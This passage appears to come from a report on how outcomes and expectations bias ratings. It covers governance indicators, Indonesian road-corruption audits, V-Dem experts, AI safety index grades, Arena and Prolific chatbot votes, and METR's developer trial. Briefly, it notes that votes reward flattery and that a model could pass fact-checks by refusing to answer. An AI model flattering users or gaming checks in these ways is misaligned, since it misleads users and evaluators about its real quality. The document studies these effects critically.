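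A result that disappears after such ordinary changes is weak evidence of contamination. But because Kaufmann and colleagues changed the formula and the sample together, their reply doesn't show which change mattered. Kurtz and Schrank also pointed out that school enrolment may reflect how effective a government is. Kaufmann and colleagues welcomed this point, replying that if enrolment partly measures true effectiveness, a test for bias should hold it constant.

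Kaufmann and colleagues also explained how the original result could arise without bias. If effective governments make countries grow faster over decades, and effectiveness changes slowly, then countries with effective governments will tend to have grown quickly in the last two years as well, even if no rater has looked at a growth figure. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the regression, recent growth remained significant in only one of the five years they checked.

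Twenty years of growth could also bias perceptions. One check was to run the same regression on a measure of professionalism in the civil service that Kurtz and Schrank had praised as free of such bias. Long-run growth was associated with higher scores on that measure too, so the link can arise without bias, but this doesn't show that the perception scores are free of it. The regression also covered only 31 countries, and its estimate for recent growth was too imprecise to be useful.

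Finally, Kaufmann and colleagues argued that even if the original result were entirely due to bias, that bias would account for only 1.6% to 5.6% of the variation in government effectiveness between countries. This is small compared with the gap between the best and worst governments, but it matters more when comparing similar countries, or one country in two different years. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the original test for 2000, a country that had grown five percentage points faster than another scored higher by 0.27 of the standard deviation across countries.

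### Why agreement between raters does not settle it

To examine the charge of business bias, Kaufmann and colleagues compared a survey of firms with other sources. Across 23 African countries, the firms' ratings of government effectiveness correlated at 0.70 with ordinary citizens' answers. Across a wider group of countries, they correlated at 0.74 with ratings by World Bank staff. The correlation with another survey of firms was only 0.43, so firms don't seem to share a single view that differs from everyone else's.

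But such agreement is poor evidence against outcome contamination. Citizens, firms and bank staff may all know that an economy is booming, and if the boom influences all their ratings, those ratings will agree. Kurtz and Schrank argued that correlations between indicators prove little unless one already knows that the indicators are valid. They also cited research showing that some sources draw on each other. Kaufmann (2007), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, replied that sources using the same reports may agree because the reports are accurate. Either explanation would produce the same correlations.

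Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a better-designed test. To find out whether think tanks favour governments that share their politics, they subtracted firms' ratings of each country from the think tanks' ratings and checked whether the difference varied between left-wing and right-wing governments. Generally it didn't. The subtraction removes the government's real quality, which is the same for both sets of raters, and leaves only their disagreement. The same method could test whether growth influences ratings if one set of raters paid much less attention to growth than the other.

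### What the World Bank changed in 2025

The World Bank revised the indicators in December 2025. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that ideology, expectations or recent events can influence perceptions. They apply stricter rules for choosing sources, exclude expert ratings that openly draw on other ratings, and advise readers to also consult administrative records and audits.

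The scores hardly change when the Bank leaves out any one of the 35 sources, gives every source equal weight, or stops filling gaps with older survey results, so no single source determines them. But the scores would pass all three checks even if all 35 sources leaned the same way after a boom, so the checks don't test for a response to growth.

One of the changes makes the indicators harder to validate. The Bank removed 27 political indicators, some because they were too vague or outside a government's control, and others because research had found only weak links between them and economic outcomes. The removal made little practical difference, since the affected scores with and without these indicators have a correlation of 0.99. But if people choose a rating's components for their links to economic success, the rating's own link to economic success isn't independent evidence that it is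 valid. An AI index would have this problem if its staff kept only the indicators that had correlated with past incidents.

The Bank has also recalculated every score back to 1996 with the new method, which should prevent the common mistake of reading a change of method as a change in a country. Kurtz and Schrank noted that Italy's rule-of-law score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, just below Tunisia's, and that the definition of "rule of law" had changed in the meantime. Italy may have become worse governed, or the new definition may have lowered its score.

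### Perceived corruption and missing money

The best way to check a rating is to measure the same quality without relying on anyone's opinion. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, did this for road projects in 477 Indonesian villages. Each village committee received government money, bought its own materials and reported what it had spent. Engineers then dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. The engineers also built four test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction. After allowing for this loss, Olken found that a little over a fifth of the reported spending was missing.

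Surveyors also asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that the project involved corruption. Olken counted refusals to answer as suspicion, and by that measure about 36% suspected some corruption. Where missing spending was 10% higher, that share was only 0.8% higher, for example 36.3% instead of 36%. The relationship was only slightly stronger after Olken corrected for measurement error, so errors in the engineers' work weren't the main reason it was weak.

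Villagers were reasonably good at noticing inflated prices, since they knew what gravel cost. But they couldn't tell how much gravel was in the road, and almost all of the missing money came from inflated quantities. Officials may have cheated this way because they knew villagers wouldn't notice.

The villagers' own characteristics also affected their answers. Among people judging the same road, men and the better educated reported more corruption. Some people are also more suspicious in general. Olken adjusted for this using villagers' answers to a question about corruption involving Indonesia's president, since everyone was judging the same person. The link between reported corruption in the road project and missing spending was statistically significant only after this adjustment. An AI index could make a similar adjustment by asking every reviewer to grade the same fictional company.

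Perceptions were also a misleading guide to the causes of corruption. Villagers suspected more corruption in ethnically mixed villages, but less money was missing there. Olken suggests that people in mixed villages trusted each other less and so went to more of the project's monitoring meetings, which discouraged theft.

The villages were part of an experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Villagers barely noticed the improvement. In some analyses, perceived corruption rose significantly in villages where officials had handed out invitations to meetings and anonymous comment forms, although the invitations and forms had no significant effect on missing spending. A government that judged its anti-corruption policies by asking villagers would have undervalued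 the audits.

These raters were villagers with no way to inspect a road, so experts with better access might be more accurate. Olken's result also concerns accuracy more than outcome contamination, since nobody had told the villagers how much money was missing. But it shows that raters can miss a large change in the quality they are rating when the change happens out of their sight. Safety reviewers who rely on a company's published documents could miss changes in its internal testing in the same way.

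### Whether democracy declined or its raters became gloomier

The same problem can affect a worldwide trend. Until 2025 the World Bank's method fixed the global average governance score at zero every year, so it couldn't show global improvement or decline. The new method lets the average change, but it assumes that each source's standards stay constant. If experts everywhere became gloomier, the indicators would show a decline even if governance hadn't changed.

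Political scientists disagree about whether this has happened to ratings of democracy. At the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, country experts score matters such as whether elections are free and fair. V-Dem's average scores have fallen over the past decade, as have those of the American organisation Freedom House. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for how harshly each expert scores, but it treats that harshness as constant over time.

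Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubted that assumption, because news coverage of democratic decline had grown and often dwelt on extreme cases such as Hungary and Russia. They looked instead at facts that need little judgment to record, and found little sign of a global decline in the past decade:

- Ruling parties and leaders had lost power at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
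- Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
- Constitutional limits on leaders had stayed the same or become slightly stronger, and leaders were not evading term limits more often.
- More journalists were going to jail than in the early 2000s, but fewer were dying because of their work.

Little and Meng didn't deny that democracy had declined in particular countries, including Hungary and Venezuela. They argued that a large worldwide decline should show up in these facts, especially in election results, because leaders who undermine democracy usually do so to stay in power.

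One objection is that supposedly objective indicators have errors and biases of their own. Someone has to decide whether a journalist died because of their work and which candidate counts as the ruling party's. Little and Meng admit that the second judgment is difficult in a few cases. A more serious objection is that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these records don't capture, such as pressuring judges or regulators. Little and Meng accept that they can't rule this out, but argue that anyone who claims it has happened on a large scale needs to provide evidence.

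The election figures are also not decisive, because incumbents lose for many reasons, including a bad economy. If voters had become more hostile to governments everywhere, incumbents who cheated more could still lose as often as before. Similarly, fewer journalists may be killed because they are safer, or because they have stopped investigating dangerous people. Like the number of accidents at an AI company, these records depend on more than the quality the experts are rating, so a disagreement between the records and the experts doesn't show which is wrong.

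### The V-Dem experiment

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, looked for the bias directly. They added a short voluntary survey to V-Dem's 2024 round of coding, and 334 experts completed it. Each answered four questions on a five-point scale:

- How had democracy changed around the world over the past decade?
- How had it changed in the expert's main country?
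- How had restaurant quality changed in that country?
- How would democracy around the world change over the next decade?

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0, a substantial decline, to 1, a substantial increase.

Of the experts, 88% believed that democracy had declined around the world. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. The regression slope was 0.44, meaning that an expert at the top of the global scale rated the local trend 0.44 higher, on average, than one at the bottom. The regression explained only 10% of the variation in local answers.

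The slope was still 0.35 after the researchers controlled for each expert's country and areas of expertise. This compares experts on the same country, so the country's real record can't explain the difference between them. But it rests on few comparisons, because the median country had only two experts in the survey. It also doesn't show which opinion came first. Pessimism about the world may have affected how experts saw their own country, or they may have generalised from the country they knew best.

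The researchers randomised the order of the questions to separate these possibilities. About half the experts answered the question about the world's past decade before the two questions about their own country, and the rest answered it after. If thinking about the world makes experts gloomier about their own country, those who answered the global question first should give lower local ratings. The restaurant question was the negative control, because a worldwide decline in democracy is no reason to think worse of local restaurants.

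| Rating of trend in own country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect was statistically significant for ratings of restaurants but not for ratings of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the question made experts gloomier in general, but that the experts did not let this mood affect their judgments about democracy, the subject they knew best.

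The data don't establish that contrast. One effect can be significant and another not even when the two are the same size, so the effects should be compared directly. The researchers did this in an appendix and found a difference of 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, which includes zero. Ratings of democracy may therefore have fallen as much as ratings of restaurants. The change in the negative control is itself a concern, because the order of the questions changed the experts' answers without giving them any new evidence.

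The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. The researchers calculated that it had an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. Another appendix result suggests some influence. Among experts who answered about the world first, local answers followed global answers more closely, with a slope of 0.60 compared with 0.31 in the other group. That difference fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance.

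Marquardt and colleagues then compared the survey answers with the scores the same experts had given in their V-Dem work. Those scores were more closely related to experts' views of their own country than to their views of the world. For indicators of liberal democracy, the slope was 0.16 for local views and 0.09 for global ones. One would expect this if experts relied mainly on local knowledge. The researchers estimated that replacing V-Dem's largely pessimistic experts with equally optimistic ones would change the median predicted trend from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, and concluded that pessimism played at most a minor role.

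But the decline in question is also small, so a bias that is small on the full scale could still be large relative to the decline. These experts recorded an average change of −0.03 in the same indicators between 2012 and 2023. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral value of 0.5. Multiplying that gap by the slope of 0.09 gives 0.03. If the whole slope were bias, it could therefore account for the whole average decline in this sample. The slope is unlikely to be all bias, since experts may have formed their view of the world partly from the countries they had just coded.

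Only about 20% of eligible experts took part, but they resembled the rest in how often they covered countries in decline and in the trends they had recorded, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. The weak treatment is a bigger problem. Experts in both groups had been hearing about democracy's decline for years, so they learned nothing new from a single question. The survey also asked for immediate reactions, unlike V-Dem's usual coding. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief reminder doesn't have a large effect on experts' ratings, but it provides little evidence about the effect of ten years of bad news.

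Several of the researchers help to produce V-Dem's data or its statistical model, so they had an interest in the result. They reduced the risk of bias by registering their main analyses in advance, publishing the unhelpful ones, and taking comments on the design from Little and Meng.

### A before-and-after test for AI grades

The same methods can show whether an AI index responds to incidents. The basic test compares the change in a company's grades after an incident with the change at companies that had no incident. This removes the effect of anything that applies equally to every company, such as a stricter panel. The criteria and reviewers should be the same in the editions before and after the incident. If the criteria have changed, reviewers can regrade the old files under the new criteria, as the World Bank recalculated its old scores.

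The test should cover practices that the incident didn't involve, along with at least one negative control. A good control is the clarity of a safety policy that each company published before the first edition and hasn't changed since. In the following invented example, reviewers give five companies grades out of 10, and one has a serious accident between the two editions.

| Invented grades | Company with accident | Average of four others | Difference in change |
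|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of model testing | 7.0 → 5.8 (−1.2) | 6.4 → 6.1 (−0.3) | −0.9 |
| Clarity of unchanged policy | 7.4 → 6.8 (−0.6) | 6.6 → 6.5 (−0.1) | −0.5 |

The company's grade for testing fell by 0.9 more than the others'. Some of that may be fair, because the accident may have revealed poor testing or the testing may have got worse. Neither explanation would justify a lower grade for the policy, which hadn't changed. If the accident damaged the reviewers' general impression of the company, and this lowered both grades equally, it accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9. The other 0.4 could come from a real decline in testing, a reasonable inference from the accident or further outcome bias, and these figures can't separate them.

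One accident is weak evidence that grades follow outcomes. Suppose the four other companies' testing grades changed by +0.2, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8, which gives the average of −0.3. The company with the accident had the largest fall of the five, but that would happen one time in five even if accidents had no effect on grades. The same result after two unrelated accidents, each in a different group of five companies, would happen by chance one time in 25. Earlier editions of the index also help, because they show whether the company's grades were falling before the accident.

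The comparison can understate the effect if an accident makes reviewers harsher towards the whole industry, the equivalent of pessimism about world democracy. This might partly explain the fall of 0.3 at the other four companies. The index's organisers can check by mixing a few unchanged files from the previous edition with the new ones. If reviewers now grade the old files lower, their standards have changed.

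Individual reviewers' grades would allow a further test. The Future of Life Institute could ask reviewers which incidents they had heard about, then compare the grades they gave the same company, as the V-Dem researchers compared experts on the same country. It could publish the result without releasing the individual grades.

None of these comparisons shows whether lowering the grade was a mistake. To find out, the people who run the index should check whether the grades from before or after an accident better predict incidents in the following years, after adjusting for how much people use each company's models. The test uses later incidents because chance affects them separately from the accident. If the later grades predict better, the reviewers probably learned something from the accident or noticed a real change. If they predict worse, the reviewers probably overreacted.

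Serious accidents are too rare for this test to work quickly. With the 2% and 10% risks used earlier, even a panel that could always tell careful developers from careless ones would need about 270 company-years of data for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With nine companies, that would take 30 years. To get an answer sooner, the people running an index have to use more frequent outcomes, such as minor incidents and near misses, and decide before grading which of them will count.

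## What users' ratings of AI models respond to

Users rate AI models far more often than experts grade AI companies, so researchers can study millions of votes and run experiments. These ratings are usually meant to measure how good a model's answers are. But users can always see how neatly and confidently a model writes, and they may also have read about it beforehand or know whether it solved their problem, all of which could affect their ratings.

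### One model, three descriptions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of what people read before they use a model. In the experiment, 162 people in the US each used a chatbot running on one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a better model from the same company for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. The reasoning and creativity scores came from a public leaderboard of users' votes, so the experiment also shows how past ratings can influence new ones.

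Before using the model, participants rated how useful and easy to use they expected it to be, and how intelligent it seemed.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness (p = 0.029) and 0.66 for intelligence (p = 0.0009). The researchers did not correct these p-values for multiple tests. Doubling them, a simple correction for two measures, would leave the intelligence gap clearly significant but raise the p-value for usefulness just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

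In the paper's description of the procedure, this first survey comes before the page. If that order is right, the page couldn't have caused the gap. But the researchers treat the page as coming first everywhere else, and chance alone would produce an intelligence gap this large less than once in 1,000 studies, so the order in the description is probably a mistake.

Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They got an image generator to copy a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. By the end, people who had read an overstated description had lowered their ratings and people who had read an understated one had raised theirs, but the gap had not closed, even though the first group was using weaker models on average. The main text gives no average ratings after use and no significance test for the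 remaining gap, so it's hard to say how much of the original difference was left.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5 scored every submission, and the scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the real model's tier. The estimate for the description was 0.14 (p = 0.28). That implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a modest effect is still possible.

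Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's impressions. In the table, a coefficient of 0.47 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
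| Gain in own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for the work itself is statistically significant. Since the researchers varied the real model and the description independently, people who judged by results should have given higher ratings after good work. But the scores for the work are noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other. If GPT-5 and the raters are equally noisy, each set of scores correlates at about 0.55 with the actual quality of a submission, and a real link between quality and ratings could appear about half its true size. The scoring was also less reliable for work done with GPT models than with Claude models.

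The coefficients for expectations are easier to produce, because someone who says a model exceeded expectations and then rates it higher has given much the same opinion twice. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, and that confidence is about the user, not the model. But one person reports expectations, confidence and the rating in one session, and a good mood would raise all three. Gains in confidence correlated at only 0.21 with the scores, which is also a reason for caution about self-reported time savings, covered in the next section.

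The models were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026, and each person took part only once. The researchers also always put the acronym task last. The descriptions made the most difference on that task, either because it was so open-ended or because their effect had built up over the session.

### Expectations when names are hidden

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards built on users' votes. Their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, while voters on those sites don't see the models' names until they have voted. The finding therefore applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings inside a company's own app.

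The best-known of these sites is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Hiding the models' names removes most of the effect of reputation, although regular users may recognise a model from its style. But hiding them doesn't stop users from expecting more of AI in general.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that the developers had frozen. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison.

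Harder questions probably explain only part of the rise. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions and the length of the conversation only reduced it to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points for easy questions in English. Although the voters changed over the period, votes from the same internet address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. New voters who arrived later were harsher in their first vote, so they had probably picked up their higher standards elsewhere. The records don't include the text of the questions or answers, so a change that the researchers couldn't measure may explain part of the trend.

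Voters' choices between the two models were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues found these choices less stable in 2023, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share fell.

A company that tracks the percentage of satisfied users could therefore see that percentage fall even if its product hasn't changed. It can check for this by having users rate a few frozen models in the same month, just as regrading old files can show whether an expert index's reviewers have become stricter. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other frozen models to correct each model's trend, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

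### An award decided by chance

Morabito and colleagues' participants had no scores to go by when they gave their final ratings. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people did learn an outcome. The 2,505 participants played an online game in which small groups worked together to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. The researchers told them that an AI manager would judge their play and award the best player an extra £0.50. The choice was actually random, so the winners had not played better on average, and any consistent difference between their ratings of the manager and the other players' ratings comes from the outcome.

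In the first experiment, some participants also read that the manager had strong problem-solving abilities, while others read that it sometimes had difficulty with complex problems. In the second experiment, participants saw a computer-generated face designed to look either more competent or less competent.

The random award of 50 pence had the largest effect on all six ratings in both experiments. It explained 4.6% to 7.5% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained in the first experiment, and 5.9% to 8.4% in the second. The test statistics and group sizes imply that winners rated the manager's competence a little over half a standard deviation higher than losers did. The written description of the manager's competence changed that rating by about 0.16 standard deviations, less than a third as much.

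Han and colleagues also surveyed participants before the game, which helps to show whether good outcomes raise ratings or bad outcomes lower them. The heart-surgery experiments left this open. Ratings rose after a win, and ratings of fairness, competence and trust fell after a loss, so both outcomes contributed to the gap. The written description mainly affected the ratings of people who had lost. Winners rated a manager with a poor description almost as highly as one with a good one.

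This is strong evidence of outcome contamination, but some of it may not be outcome bias. The players didn't know that the choice was random, so someone who had played well and lost could reasonably take the loss as a sign of a poor judge. The winners also had money and praise to be pleased about, although Brownback and Kuhn's third parties punished bad luck without any such stake. The size of the effect may differ for a chatbot that answers questions rather than a manager that gives out an award. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a user rating a coding assistant after finding out whether the program runs. If the program fails because of a fault in other software, the assistant may get the blame.

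### When users can't tell whether an answer is right

Arena voters usually vote before they use the answer, so the outcome can't bias their votes. But they have to guess whether the answer will work, and they may judge it by how it sounds.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early test of this. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the confident answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

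Ratings of how assertive an answer sounded correlated at 0.68 with ratings of its overall quality. This doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may deserve a more assertive tone. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing and the models are now very old.

The experiment also included a kind of negative control, in which crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer the same model had written to a different question. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Crowdworkers still rated them worse on both counts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall opinion of an answer and then see errors that fit it, which is a halo effect.

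*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also finds that users miss errors. In a fact-check of 50 items from conversations that users had rated, only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. In another, the user was an expert on Italian comics and kept testing the model until it made something up. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the same person could judge some answers well and others poorly.

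In July 2026, Arena published a much larger fact check, in which automated search agents tested over 2 million claims from about 170,000 of its comparisons against the web. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true. Models that users preferred were only slightly more factual, and most of the top models lost points when Arena counted accuracy as well as votes. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

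The most detailed evidence on what wins votes is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 50,769 blind votes on 51 models up to June 2026. Prolific recruits people for research, including the experiments by Morabito, Han, Hosking and their colleagues, so it has an interest in showing that human ratings are worth paying for. A language model scored each conversation for qualities such as flattery, and Prolific estimated how much each quality helped an answer win, after adjusting for how good each model was overall. The last column shows how an otherwise even contest would change if one answer scored one standard deviation higher on that quality.

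| Quality | Effect on odds of winning | Chance of winning an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | ×1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | ×1.12 | 53% |
| Length | ×0.96 | 49% |
| Confidence that matches the evidence | ×0.91 | 48% |

People therefore reward effective answers most, but they also reward flattery and slightly penalise appropriate caution, as Hosking and colleagues' results would suggest. Without adjusting for each model's quality, flattery appears to raise the odds by 33% instead of 12%. A developer who trained a model on the raw votes would therefore reward flattery more than people do.

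Prolific's participants rated each model on four qualities as well as overall. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in these five ratings, which Prolific interprets as a halo effect. Some of this shared variation may reflect real differences between models, because a better model may do better on all four qualities. About 17% of votes went against the voter's own rating on at least one quality, so people do distinguish between the qualities to some extent.

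### Adjusting votes for style

Most leaderboards turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Leaderboards usually multiply β by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger model.

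In August 2024 Arena's researchers introduced an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the length of the answers and for their headings, bold text and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The fitting procedure estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the strengths of all the models.

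Suppose users compare A and B 2,000 times. In half of the comparisons, A's answer is three times as long as B's, so z = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In the other half, the answers are the same length, so z = 0.

| Invented votes | z | Contests | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is three times as long | 0.5 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Answers are equally long | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

A wins 1,100 contests, or 55%. Without style control, β_A − β_B = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, which puts A 35 points ahead. With style control, the contests between equally long answers give β_A − β_B = 0. The other contests then give 0.5γ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so γ = 0.81. Style control therefore attributes all of A's lead to length and rates the two models equally.

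That result is right if voters simply like long answers. But A may write at length only when it has more useful content to include, and voters may be rewarding that content. Style control would then remove a real advantage, and the votes would look the same in both cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To solve it, researchers would need to vary an answer's style at random while keeping its content the same.

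A bias towards the answer on the left is easier to correct, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes such a bias in contests that began in the middle of an ordinary conversation. In the same contests, a model also had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had been answering. Arena added a term to the formula for each effect in May 2026. It is less clear that the second effect is a bias, since a model from the same company might continue the conversation better.

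Style control can change rankings a great deal. When Arena introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the adjustment, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied a similar method to 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th.

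Zilinskas and colleagues' estimates also depend on which other factors they adjust for. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning when they adjusted only for formatting, but 11% higher odds when they also adjusted for length and language. With all three adjustments, the increase was 16% when users voted after a single question and 3% when they voted after a longer exchange. People who read more may pay less attention to formatting, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

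If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the raw one with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks, though none of the differences was clearly significant. Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes an answer useful, so the comparison can't show which ranking is best. But it doesn't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is closer to real ability, and Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both raw and adjusted rankings.

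The adjustment also has to fit the site and the period. Length was the most important element of style on Arena in 2024, but longer answers were slightly less likely to win in Prolific's data. In 2025 Arena made the unadjusted formula the default again for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there.

### What users know that records don't

The person who asked a question often knows best whether the answer was useful. This is a reason not to replace users' ratings with fact-checks and records of success, despite the evidence so far. A fact-checker can confirm that every step of a recipe is correct without knowing that the user has no oven. Arena similarly notes that a model could pass its fact-checks by refusing to provide any information.

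Prolific's data support this. Answers that fitted the user's own situation were more likely to win, even after Prolific adjusted for how well they achieved the user's goal. Some participants complained that a model was slow or wrote far too much but chose it anyway because the content was better. Prolific also tried to predict votes from the conversations, using many measured features and a language model that read both answers, and never got more than about 66% right. The remaining votes may depend on information that only the user has, or on chance. Asking the same people to judge the same answers twice would help distinguish the two, but Prolific hasn't done that yet.

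Blind votes also contain a good deal of information about ability. The votes that had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch index came from ordinary French speakers who asked whatever they liked and didn't know which models were answering. Adjusting Prolific's ranking for flattery, length and unjustified confidence hardly changed it (the two versions had a correlation of 0.99). A bias can affect many votes and still have little effect on a ranking if it helps most models about equally, or mainly helps models that are already near the bottom.

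Users' ratings are therefore most useful for comparing anonymous models in the same period, on questions that users can judge. Users can say whether an answer was clear and dealt with their problem, but someone else should check the facts. Users' behaviour has the same limitation as their votes. Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents on signals such as whether users download the files the agents produce or ask them to try again, but a user who doesn't notice a mistake in a spreadsheet will still download it.

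## Reported and measured gains from AI tools

Someone who uses AI on a task doesn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate this by choosing at random which tasks people may do with AI. METR did this with programmers and also asked them how much faster they thought AI made them. METR's study is the best-documented comparison of skilled people's ratings of AI with its measured effect on their work.

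### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment, which used the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

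The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The evidence for the overestimate is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The study had only 16 developers, so the true slowdown could be close to zero. But even if it were 2%, the developers' estimate would be too favourable by 22 percentage points.

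Becker and colleagues checked the times that developers logged themselves against screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% according to the logs and 25% according to the recordings, which suggests that the logged times were more reliable than the developers' opinions.

The developers were also fairly good at forecasting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which they could not observe directly because they did each task only once. Their ratings hardly followed the outcome, whereas ratings in the heart-surgery experiments followed it too closely. The developers' ratings instead stayed near what they had expected, much as descriptions read beforehand continued to affect people's ratings of chatbots.

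Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. That can't explain why outside experts made a larger error. Becker and colleagues offered these experts money for accurate predictions. On average, the 34 economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

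The developers' optimism may have contributed to the slowdown. They were free to ignore the AI, so they should have lost little time if they had known when it would slow them down. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among five likely causes, along with unreliable AI output and the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

The 19% figure is out of date, since it describes much weaker models than today's. It also comes from a setting where experienced people had little need of help. The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and misjudge whether it saves them time.

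### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

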